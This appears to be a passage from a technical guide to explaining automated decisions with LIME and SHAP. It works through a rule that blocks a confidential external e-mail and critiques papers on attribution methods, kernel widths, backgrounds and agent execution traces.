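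An analyst could explain most of this score by multiplying each feature by its weight. That leaves only the Isolation Forest's contribution, at most 8 points, for LIME or SHAP to explain. Pandey and colleagues instead ran SHAP on a separate XGBoost classifier, which is not part of the formula. They labeled its training data by trust-score range, so the classifier may approximate the gate quite well, but the SHAP values explain the classifier rather than the gate itself.

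Their sample record makes the mismatch visible. The session scored 87.3, and the gate restricted it.

| Feature | Value in the record | Weight in the formula | Reported SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP reputation | 12 out of 100 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Login time | 02:47, outside the user's usual hours | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Call rate | 847 an hour | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Device trust | 34 out of 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
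| Failed logins | 7 in ten minutes | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity of the resource | high | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Country | unusual for the user | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Session length | normal | 0.08 | −0.04 |

A feature can directly add at most its weight, but all seven positive values are larger than the weights beside them. IP reputation gets 0.31. Even if it were credited with the whole anomaly term, it could reach only 0.22 + 0.08 = 0.30. The seven values exceed their weights by 0.40 in total, five times the most that the anomaly term can add.

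The eight values add up to 1.28, which is also too large because the formula's highest possible score is 1.08. This record scored 0.873 on the same scale, so SHAP values for the trust score would have to add up to 0.873 minus the starting value.

The numbers could still be correct for the XGBoost classifier if they are log-odds, which can add up to 1.28. But Pandey and colleagues present them as contributions to the trust score, and a security team would read them that way in an audit record. They may not even belong to this record. The three largest, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.22, exactly match the average sizes of those features' SHAP values across all 8,500 records. The preprint calls the record representative, so similar values would be unsurprising, but it would be strange for all three to match exactly by chance.

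The weights also show how close the session came to a different outcome, which the SHAP values do not. A login during the user's usual hours would have lowered the score by 18 points to 69.3, so the gate would have asked for the extra authentication step. Even if the anomaly term had risen by its full 8 points, the score would have stayed below 80. No single feature change could have let the session continue without that step, because the score had to fall by more than 37 points and the largest weight and the anomaly term together are worth only 30.

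The choice of inputs also affects this example. IP reputation and country both come from the source address, so the explanation divides the credit for that address between two features.

The notes printed beside the values compare the session with the user's own habits. For example, 847 calls an hour is 4.2 times this user's normal rate. SHAP instead compares the session with the background or training data. In the preprint's dataset, 15% of the records simulate attacks and another 25% are medium risk, so comparing a session with all of them does not show how it differs from this user's normal activity. All the records are synthetic, and Pandey and colleagues describe their results as indicative rather than validated.

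They applied LIME to the Isolation Forest for 500 high-risk decisions. They report that LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most influential features in 91.4% of cases, and they call this strong evidence that the explanations are consistent across models. This agreement doesn't show that either explanation is faithful to the gate, because LIME described the Isolation Forest and SHAP described XGBoost, while the decision came from a weighted sum that neither method examined. Even if both methods were perfectly faithful to their own models, agreement would show only that the two models relied on similar features. A program that ignored the models and always printed "IP reputation, login time, call rate" might also agree with SHAP most of the time, since those three features dominate the dataset. Agreement on the top three features also would not reveal that the attribution sizes were wrong, as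 they are in the sample record.

The preprint's reason for using different methods is that SHAP's method for trees does not work on an Isolation Forest. That is doubtful, because an Isolation Forest consists of trees, and SHAP's documentation lists most tree-based models from scikit-learn as supported. Pandey and colleagues used scikit-learn. Running both methods on the same model would at least have compared two explanations of the same thing. The formula for the gate's actual score was already available.

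### Attributions and execution traces for agents

When the question is about the agent rather than the gate, an analyst can use an execution trace of the whole run, which lists the agent's actions, its tool calls and what it observed after each one. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare these traces with feature attributions in *From Features to Actions*. They argue that attributions suit a system that turns one input into one output, but cannot reliably show where a run of many steps went wrong.

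They first classified job advertisements as IT or non-IT, a task that suits attributions. They then changed the data slightly and measured how similar the ranking of features remained, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The rankings scored 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. These scores measure stability, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

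They then collected traces from agents on two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and AssistantBench has 33 tasks that require searching the web. The airline agent used OpenAI's o4-mini, and the web agent used GPT-4.1. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded and marked violations of six requirements, including state tracking, which means keeping an accurate picture of what has happened so far.

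On the airline tasks, GPT-5 marked a state-tracking violation in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with such a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. On the web tasks, using the wrong tool was the clearest sign of failure. GPT-5 marked it in 48.4% of failed runs and in none of the successful ones, but only two runs succeeded.

The airline figures also come from only 50 runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper's own outcome counts are 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs and six requirements, the link between poor state tracking and failure is plausible but not firmly established.

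To include SHAP in the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes/no marks, one for each requirement. They fitted a logistic regression to predict success from those marks and applied SHAP to it. The largest average SHAP values were for following the user's intent (0.473), state tracking (0.422) and correct tool calls (0.415). The other three requirements ranged from 0.090 to 0.122.

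These numbers explain the regression, not the agent, as the paper acknowledges. Their sizes can also mislead, because averaging absolute values hides the direction of each association. Incorrect tool calls ranked almost as high as poor state tracking, but they were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%). A developer who used the ranking as a list of faults to fix might spend time on incorrect tool calls that did no harm, or that occurred only because the agent was attempting more.

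The experiment does show that six marks per run are too few to locate a mistake, but this follows from the design, because the marks don't record when anything happened. SHAP therefore could not identify a faulty step, while GPT-5 could read every step. A fairer test would use the steps as features, removing or changing them one at a time and rerunning the agent. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attributions for individual steps can be informative if the analyst also knows the agent's state and available actions at that point, but they did not test this.

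They also did not test whether the violations that GPT-5 marked caused the failures. They describe their conclusions as mainly correlational and note that the model's judgements are partly subjective. If an agent opens the wrong folder six steps before it tries to send the confidential file, a trace can show the analyst where to look. To find out whether opening that folder led to the blocked e-mail, she would have to correct that step and rerun the agent from there, probably several times, because the agent may not choose the same steps each time.

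## Explaining one decision with LIME

With its default settings, LIME ranks the facts of the blocked e-mail wrongly. It gives M, the managed device, by far the largest number of the four, although E, C and N caused the block. The error comes from how LIME chooses and weights its altered copies of the request, and an analyst who knows these steps can detect it.

### The steps of the algorithm

Given a request, x, described in readable features, LIME works as follows:

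1. It makes an altered copy of the request, z, by keeping some features and changing others. A list z′ records a 1 for each feature it kept and a 0 for each feature it changed.
2. It runs the gate on the copy and records the score, f(z).
3. It gives the copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original request.
4. After N copies, it picks at most K features and fits a weighted linear formula, the surrogate, that predicts the scores from z′.
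5. It reports the surrogate's coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over all copies z

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

G is the set of permitted surrogates, here linear formulas, and g is one of them. L is the weighted squared error between the outputs of g and the gate f. The weight π(z) falls as the distance D between the copy z and the request x grows, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate with the lowest L + Ω(g).

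Finding the best K features exactly is too hard, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick K features with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit those features by least squares. According to LIME's documentation, the software instead adds features one at a time if K is 6 or less, and otherwise takes the ones with the largest weights. It then fits them with ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero. The defaults for tables are 5,000 copies and K = 10.

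The documentation also says that for a field with a fixed set of values, such as department, the software draws a new value according to how often each one occurs in the training data, then records whether it matches the original. The software groups the values of numeric fields by quartiles of the training data, and by default it does not centre the new values on the request. Many copies therefore differ a lot from the request, and only the weights make the explanation local.

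### LIME on the example rule

The software is designed for probabilities, but Ribeiro and colleagues' definition also allows f to be a yes/no indicator, so an analyst can wrap the example gate in a function that returns 1 for block and 0 for allow. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose we toss a fair coin to decide whether to keep or flip each of the four facts in each copy.

With straight-line distance, D² is the number of flipped facts, so every flip multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor. The weighted share of copies that keep a given fact, p, is the same for all four facts, and the facts stay independent after weighting. p is 1/2 when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, and it approaches 1 as the kernel narrows.

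When facts are flipped independently of each other, the least-squares coefficient for a fact is the average score of the copies that keep it minus the average score of the copies that flip it.

The copies that flip M have an unmanaged device, and the gate blocks them all, so their average is 1. Among the copies that keep M, the gate blocks only those that also keep E, C and N, so their average is p³. The coefficient of M is the difference, p³ − 1, or −(1 − p³).

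The gate blocks a copy that flips E only if M is flipped too, so the average is 1 − p. If a copy keeps E, the gate blocks it when M is flipped or when M, C and N are all kept, so the average is 1 − p + p³. The difference is p³. C and N get the same number because the rule treats them the same way as E.

With equal weights, the surrogate is

g(z′) = 0.8125 − 0.875·z_M + 0.125·z_E + 0.125·z_C + 0.125·z_N

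The minus sign on M correctly describes the copies, since the gate blocks fewer of those with a managed device. But M's number is seven times the size of the others, so a reader who sorts by size would conclude that the device was the main reason for the block. The surrogate accounts for 83% of the variation in the gate's answers (R² = 0.83), which most analysts would accept. However, on the blocked e-mail itself, where all four z's are 1, the surrogate gives 0.31 and the gate gives 1.

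### Kernel width

A very narrow kernel gives the right answer. As p approaches 1, M's coefficient approaches 0 and the other three approach 1, which matches how the verdict responds when somebody changes one fact of the e-mail at a time. The ranking changes at p ≈ 0.79, where 1 − p³ equals p³.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give LIME's kernel as exp(−d²/2ν²), where d is the distance and ν is the width, and note that the version for tables uses straight-line distance. LIME's documentation gives the default width for tables as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is 1.5 for four facts. One flip then multiplies the weight by 0.80, which puts the default at p = 0.56 on this scale.

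| Kernel width | p | M | E, C and N, each | R² | Surrogate's score for the e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.50 | −0.88 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 (default) | 0.56 | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 0.61 | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.32 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.996 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The default is close to no weighting. (The formula in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper lacks the 2 in the denominator, but using it with the same width raises p only to 0.61, and M still comes first.) Adding facts makes the default even less local. With twenty yes/no facts, p falls to 0.51. A copy with every fact flipped has 41% of the original's weight, however many facts there are. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps the same explainer but sets the default width to 25. With four facts, the weights of the nearest and farthest copies then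 differ by less than 1%. Because defaults differ between packages, two analysts who both report "LIME with default settings" can get different numbers.

R² is a poor basis for choosing the width. Among the first four rows, it is highest with no weighting, where the ranking is worst. The surrogate's score for the original request is more informative, and the software returns it along with R². If the surrogate gives 0.40 where the gate gives 1, it does not describe the gate at the one request the analyst asked about.

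However, a small gap doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. The unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop is blocked for two separate reasons, so no single change lifts the block. The same derivation gives a coefficient of 1 − p³ for the unmanaged device and (1 − p)p² for each of E, C and N. At the default width these are 0.83 and 0.14, which is a fair summary. At a width of 0.3 they are 0.01 and 0.004. The surrogate then matches the gate's score almost perfectly, because it returns 1 for everything nearby, but the coefficients are too small to show the employee why the e-mail was blocked. A width that is right for the original e-mail therefore produces an almost blank explanation for this one. The third e-mail, from an unmanaged laptop with an approval on file, is easier to explain. At any width, the device's coefficient is at least 0.85 and every other fact's is between −0.15 and 0.15.

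An analyst also can't keep narrowing the kernel, because the ridge penalty eventually shrinks the coefficients toward zero. The numbers in the table leave out this penalty, which hardly matters when the 5,000 copies carry plenty of weight. At a width of 0.3, each copy with one flipped fact has a weight of only 0.004. About 1,250 of the copies have exactly one flip, and their combined weight is less than that of five unflipped copies. With the usual penalty of 1, the coefficients of E, C and N drop from 0.99 to about 0.54. At a width of 0.2, all four coefficients round to zero. The documentation of another implementation, from deel-ai, describes the same failure when the width does not grow with the size of the input. All the similarities end up close to 0, and the results are poor or NaN.

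Text explanations are just as sensitive. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counts against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and they do not find the default satisfactory. An analyst can run LIME at several widths and report which facts change sign or rank, because readers need to know this and cannot see it in a single list of coefficients.

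### Which values the copies use

The fair coin was a simplification. The software draws values according to their frequency in the training data, so each fact has its own p, and the three facts that jointly caused the block no longer get equal numbers.

Suppose that 95% of the e-mails in the training data came from managed devices, 30% went to outside recipients, 10% had confidential attachments and 80% had no approval on file. At the default width, the coefficients become:

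| Fact | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| M, managed device | −0.96 |
| C, confidential attachment | 0.28 |
| E, external recipient | 0.10 |
| N, approval missing | 0.04 |

The rule requires E, C and N equally, but C scores highest because it is the rarest. A copy that keeps C will often keep the other facts the rule requires, whereas a copy that keeps N will usually lack C. N ranks last and looks like noise, even though it is the fact the employee could fix most easily. An analyst can avoid this by giving the software her own table of value frequencies, with each fact true half the time. The three facts then tie again, though M still ranks first at the default width.

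Dependence between fields causes a more serious problem. Suppose the company records approvals only for confidential attachments. Flipping C and N independently then produces e-mails with a public attachment and an approval that nobody would have requested. The example rule gives a definite answer for these e-mails. A trained classifier also returns scores for them, and LIME fits its surrogate to those scores along with the rest. But the classifier's training data contained no such e-mails, so these scores may have little to do with how it scores real requests.

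*Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) shows how large the difference can be. It plots records from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, together with LIME's altered copies, all compressed to two dimensions, and the two clouds of points have visibly different shapes. The paper proposes training a data generator on real records and using it to make the copies, so that dependent fields change together. But if two facts nearly always change together in the copies, a linear fit cannot separate their effects on the score, and small chance differences in the sample determine how much weight each one gets. The original LIME package still draws fields separately, and its list of planned work, which uithub reproduces, includes finding better ways to sample around a row of a table.

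An analyst can check whether the copies are realistic by training a simple classifier to distinguish them from real requests. If the classifier does this easily, she should find which fields it relies on, then either drop impossible combinations of values or merge those fields into one feature.

### What LIME recovers from simple rules on text

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to classify product reviews using at most ten words per prediction. LIME's ten-word lists had a recall of over 90%, meaning they included over 90% of the words the models used. This is strong evidence that LIME finds the features a model relies on. But recall does not depend on the order of the words, their signs or the size of their coefficients, so an explanation of the example rule with M at −0.83 would still get a perfect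 score.

Mardaoui and Garreau went further and derived the coefficients mathematically. LIME makes copies of a text by picking a random number of words and deleting every occurrence of each. One of their test rules returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With z₁, z₂ and z₃ standing for the three words, the rule is

g = z₁ + (1 − z₁)·z₂·z₃

which has the same structure as the example rule. Their proof rests on a useful property: with enough copies, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. It is therefore enough to know what LIME does with a single product such as z₂·z₃. It gives sizeable positive coefficients to the words in the product. The coefficients of all other words shrink towards zero as the text gets longer, provided the kernel is wide. On a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, 100 runs at the default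 settings matched the predicted values. The three words in the rule stood out, and "food" got the most.

The same method works for the e-mail, where the example rule equals 1 − M + M·E·C·N. The product adds p³ to the coefficient of each of the four facts, and the term −M subtracts 1 from M's coefficient. This gives the coefficients derived above.

Mardaoui and Garreau conclude that LIME provably gives meaningful explanations of simple rules. Their theorem supports this if "meaningful" means that LIME picks out the words that appear in the rule. M appears in the example rule, so a large number for M is consistent with the theorem, even though M had nothing to do with this block. An operator can therefore use LIME to find out whether a gate reads the device field, but the blocked employee wants to know what caused this block.

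They also studied models that add up a score for each word. For these models, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the word's true contribution, so LIME ranks the words correctly but overstates the size of their contributions.

The theory does not show that 5,000 copies are enough. The number of copies the theorem requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²). At the default width for text, ν = 0.25, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. This bound is too loose to predict much about practice, where the 100 runs agreed well, so the analyst has to check stability herself.

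LIME also cannot give a coefficient to a word that is missing from the text, however many copies it uses, because it only deletes words. If a scored gate flags an e-mail because a required disclaimer is missing, LIME can list only words that are present, so it cannot show the reason.

### Random seeds and the number of copies

LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run on the same request can give a different explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, call this inconsistency, and use "unstable" only for explanations that change a lot when the request changes a little. The stability scores in *From Features to Actions* come from changing the data slightly, so they do not measure how much an explanation varies between random seeds. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of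 uncertainty. Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, cite earlier work that identified random sampling as one cause of LIME's lack of robustness.

For the example rule, with equal weights and 5,000 copies, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.006, so M's −0.875 and the others' 0.125 barely change between runs. With 100 copies it is about 0.04, and E's coefficient could easily fall anywhere between 0.04 and 0.21. The order of E, C and N would then change on almost every run, and someone who saw only one run might wrongly tell the employee that the attachment mattered more than the approval.

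With so few facts, the analyst can avoid this noise by sending each of the sixteen possible requests to the gate once and applying the weights. For a larger gate, more copies reduce the noise but take longer to run. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 copies on a laptop, and about ten minutes for a large image network. A language-model judge that takes one second per request would need 83 minutes for 5,000 copies if it handled them one at a time.

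Fixing the random seed makes a LIME run repeatable, which is useful for an audit record, but the result still comes from only one random draw. An analyst has to run LIME with several seeds and compare the coefficients to see how much they vary.

### BayesLIME

BayesLIME, a method by Slack and colleagues, estimates this noise from a single run. It models each score as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error, which can be larger for copies far from the request. Under these assumptions, it computes a credible interval for each coefficient, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability, such as 95%.

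In an example from COMPAS, ordinary LIME with 100 copies produced a ranking that contradicted the one it produced with 2,000. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped at 100 copies, so the ranking was not yet settled. At 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to show that the feature "Female" mattered most.

BayesLIME can also estimate how many more copies an explanation needs. After S initial copies, the number still to come is

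G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/c)²) − S

where s² is the surrogate's average weighted squared error so far, π̄ is the average weight of the copies, W is the interval width the analyst wants, and c is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The derivation assumes that each feature is present in half of the copies.

For the example rule with equal weights, s² is about 0.043 and π̄ is 1. If the analyst sets W to 0.1, the formula gives a total of 66 copies. But the proof sets W equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width of a 95% interval. To get an interval with a full width of 0.1, she has to set W to 0.05, which raises the total to 264.

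Those 264 copies would place M's coefficient between about −0.93 and −0.83. This interval is correct, because LIME converges to −0.875 with equal weights, but it would also make the analyst more confident in a misleading ranking. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited copies, uncertainty about the coefficients vanishes, while the error term converges to the mismatch between the linear surrogate and the gate. An analyst should therefore report the error term next to the intervals. The error term is an average over the copies, so it can understate the error at the request itself. In the example, the surrogate's typical error is 0.21, but its score for the blocked e-mail differs from the gate's by 0.69.

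BayesLIME can also save queries by choosing its copies. It fits a first surrogate on a small batch, generates candidate copies, and sends the gate mainly those whose scores the surrogate predicts with the least certainty. Slack and colleagues report that this reaches a given certainty up to twice as fast as random sampling, and that their explanations are 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. That gain in stability must come from the number or choice of copies rather than from the intervals because, as they point out, BayesLIME's central estimates are identical to LIME's when both use the same copies and weights.

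### How many features to keep

The limit K can remove all the true reasons from an explanation. At the default width, with K set to 1, LIME keeps only M, with a weight of −0.83. The employee would learn that her managed laptop counted against blocking the e-mail, but not why it was blocked.

With K set to 3, LIME keeps M and two of the other three facts. E, C and N have equal coefficients, so which one drops out depends on sampling noise, and the missing approval can appear in the explanation on one run but not on the next. Each run may look reasonable, but the output doesn't show that the omitted fact was tied with two of the facts LIME kept.

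Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could depend on how much the user can handle. That suits a reader with little time, but a cut between two features with nearly equal coefficients is arbitrary. An analyst can fit all the features, look for a clear drop in the size of the coefficients, and cut there. If there is no clear drop, she can rerun LIME with other seeds and list every feature that appears in any run.

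She should also be careful how she describes the numbers. According to the package's README, subtracting a word's weight from the predicted probability estimates what would happen if the word were removed. For the blocked e-mail at the default width, this predicts that getting an approval would lower the block score from 1 to 0.83, but the score actually falls to 0 and the gate allows the e-mail.

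## Explaining one decision with SHAP

The SHAP values for the blocked e-mail depend on the background, which is the set of other e-mails the analyst compares it with. Of the four facts, the managed device gets the largest value with one background, but it gets exactly zero with another. Both results are correct Shapley values, so an analyst who reports one has to say which background produced it.

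### The Shapley value and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, devised the value in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Let v(S) be what a group S would earn by itself. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the total when he or she joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

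φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ], summed over every group S that lacks player i

Here n is the number of players and |S| is the number of players in the group S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Four axioms single out this division:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
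- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: if someone merges two games by adding their payoffs, each player's value is the sum of his or her values in the two games.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify as fair. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The paper also shows that, without additivity, a method could satisfy the remaining axioms by giving dummy features no credit and splitting the credit equally among the other features. In a weighted sum, that method would give a feature with weight 0.04 as much credit as one with weight 0.22.

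Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for SHAP uses only three properties, because they believed that symmetry followed from them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that it doesn't, using a method that always adds the features in one fixed order. If we start from a harmless request and add the e-mail's facts in the order M, E, C, N, the verdict changes only when we add N, so N gets 1 and the other facts get 0. This method has all three properties, but its numbers are not Shapley values, so the analyst has to require symmetry as well.

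### From a gate to a game

To apply the formula to a gate, we treat the features as players and the gate's output as the payoff. A gate cannot evaluate an e-mail with a fact missing, so SHAP fills the gap from the background. The value of a set of features is the expected output when those features keep the blocked request's values and the rest come from the background:

v(S) = average of f(x on S, b on the other features), over the requests b in the background

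Suppose that in the background each of the four facts is true half the time, independently of the others. All sixteen requests are then equally common. The gate blocks nine of them, so v of the empty set, called the base value, is 9/16. If we keep only M, eight requests with a managed device remain and the gate blocks one, which makes v 1/8. E, C and N play the same part in the rule, so only the number of them that we keep matters:

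| How many of E, C and N we keep | v without M | v with M | M's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 | 1/8 | −7/16 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

M joins first, second, third or last equally often, so its Shapley value is the plain average of the last column, −17/64. By efficiency, the four values add up to 1 − 9/16, or 28/64. The values of the other three facts therefore add up to 45/64, and by symmetry each is 15/64.

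9/16 − 17/64 + 15/64 + 15/64 + 15/64 = 1

In decimals, M gets −0.27 and the others 0.23 each. M's lead is far smaller than under LIME's default settings, which gave M −0.83 and the others 0.17, but its score is still the largest in magnitude even though M belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses the same uniform, independent background and proves that arbitrarily many yes/no classifiers have unsatisfactory SHAP scores, so a more accurate calculation would not remove the problem.

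The gate blocks the unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop for two separate reasons. SHAP assigns 17/64, or 0.27, to the unmanaged device and 11/192, or 0.06, to each of E, C and N. With a narrow kernel, LIME returned an almost blank explanation of this e-mail. SHAP has no kernel width to set, and by the efficiency property its values must sum to the difference between the verdict and the base value.

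### How the background changes the numbers

Now suppose the background is a single harmless request with a managed device, an internal recipient, a public attachment and an approval on file. The base value is 0, and the output stays at 0 until E, C and N have all been added. Adding M to any set never changes the output, so M gets 0, and the other three get 1/3 each.

If we change only the device in that harmless request to an unmanaged one, the base value becomes 1, because the gate blocks the request we are comparing with. M gets −3/4 and the others 1/4 each, for a total of 0. The values then describe the difference between two blocked requests, which is of little use to an employee who wants to know why the gate blocked her e-mail.

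With a background of many requests, each SHAP value is the average of the values computed against each background request separately. This explains M's −17/64 in the 50/50 calculation. The device is managed in half of the sixteen background requests, and M gets 0 against each of those, so its whole value comes from comparisons with e-mails sent from unmanaged devices.

The next table adds the mail traffic assumed earlier for LIME and treats its four facts as independent.

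| Background | Base value | M | E | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact true half the time | 0.56 | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Harmless request, managed device | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Harmless request, unmanaged device | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The company's traffic | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

With the company's traffic as the background, M gets almost no attribution because few devices in that traffic are unmanaged. The missing approval also gets very little, as it did from LIME, because most e-mails lack one.

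A smaller rule shows how far the shares can move. Suppose a gate blocks mail that is both external and confidential, and the two facts are independent. If a share e of the background is external and a share c is confidential, then for a blocked e-mail

φ(external) = (1 − e)(1 + c)/2  
φ(confidential) = (1 − c)(1 + e)/2

In a sales department where 90% of mail is external and 10% is confidential, SHAP assigns 0.055 to the external recipient and 0.855 to the confidential content. In a legal department where 10% is external and 90% is confidential, the two values swap. With an empty reference (an e-mail that is neither external nor confidential), each feature gets 0.5. The rule and the e-mail being explained are the same in all three cases. An operator who recalculates the background every month could therefore see a feature's importance change even though the gate has not changed, and an auditor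 needs a copy of the background to reproduce the numbers.

Neither kind of background is right for every question. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favours the average output as the starting point, arguing that it is more intuitive than a single reference, which can be arbitrary. But Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case whose outcome equals the average. Here the average is 9/16, while each e-mail is either blocked or not. An operator who wants to know why this e-mail stood out from ordinary traffic can still use the average, because her question is partly about rarity.

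Sundararajan and Najmi, like Fernández-Loría and colleagues, would choose a reference to suit the reader. It should match her on anything she cannot change, such as her age, so that those features get no credit. If the employee has to write to this client, the reference should be an external e-mail from a managed device with a public attachment and an approval on file. C and N then get 1/2 each, and she can act on both. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that choosing a reference adds a burden for the analyst and the reader, and that sometimes no reference is clearly better than the others.

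### Independent or conditional replacement

The company's real facts are not independent. Suppose again that it records approvals only for confidential attachments. Consider 1,000 past e-mails, all sent from managed devices to outside recipients. Of these, 900 had a public attachment and no approval, 50 had a confidential attachment with an approval, and 50 had a confidential attachment without one. The gate blocked only the last 50, so the base value is 0.05, and the SHAP values of C and N for a blocked e-mail must sum to 0.95.

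When we keep "confidential" and drop the approval status, independent replacement (also called marginal or interventional) draws the status from all 1,000 e-mails. Since 95% of them have no approval, v(C) = 0.95. Conditional replacement draws only from past e-mails that share the facts we kept. Half of the 100 confidential e-mails have no approval, so v(C) = 0.5. The resulting SHAP values are 0.90 for C and 0.05 for N with independent replacement, and 0.70 for C and 0.25 for N with conditional replacement.

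Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, then approximated it with independent replacement. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent replacement in the first place. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

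The paper's simplest example is a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, where the two inputs always have the same value. In an e-mail version, the gate blocks a message if the recipient is external. The log also records whether the message left through the outbound server, but the gate never reads that field. If half of all mail is external, conditional replacement gives each field 0.25 for a blocked message, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the gate checks the server. Independent replacement gives 0.5 to the recipient and 0 to the server.

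Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument, which separates the facts of the real e-mail from the program's input values. In the world, a confidential attachment may lead to an approval, but inside the program the inputs affect only the output, not one another. If we set one input by hand, the others keep their usual distribution because our change does not affect the facts in the world. Independent replacement therefore computes exactly the expected output after such an intervention, and we can calculate it without knowing how the facts cause one another.

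Their experiments support this less than they appear to. The experiments compared the errors of the two approaches on linear functions over 1,000 runs, some with simulated data and others with smartphone sensor data containing 10,299 records. Independent replacement came closer to the true contributions. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is the number that independent replacement gives for any linear function. Anyone who thinks that a correlated feature deserves credit would reject that definition.

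Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection that conditional replacement needs past requests that match the kept features, and detailed data may contain none. If every value in a request is unique, keeping any one feature leaves only the request itself as a match. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same attribution whatever the model does. An e-mail's timestamp, size and message ID are close to unique. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients that ignored seven of the ten features. The conditional method still gave those seven non-zero attributions, and a tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten attributions identical. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close the values have to be.

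The best argument for conditional replacement is that it can reveal discrimination through proxies. Suppose a company forbids its gate to treat contractors differently from employees. The gate doesn't read employment status, but it reads the device model, and only contractors use the sender's model. Independent replacement gives employment status a SHAP value of 0, while conditional replacement gives it a positive value because learning that the sender is a contractor changes the expected verdict. Kumar and colleagues compare this to redlining, in which a lender discriminates by neighbourhood instead of race, and cite researchers who want audits to detect that kind of indirect influence.

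Replacing features independently also produces requests that cannot occur, as LIME does. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model's third feature is always the product of the other two, so replacing it alone breaks that relation. They cite researchers who exploited such inputs by building models that discriminated on real cases but not on artificial ones.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 rather than favoring conditional replacement, partly because the conditional numbers change when somebody adds a redundant field. For the rule that blocks external, confidential mail, with each fact true half the time, the two facts get 0.375 each. If the mail system records confidentiality in both the file's label and the message header, conditional replacement gives the external recipient 0.417 and each confidentiality field 0.167. The recipient then looks two and a half times as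 important as either field, even though the gate's decisions haven't changed.

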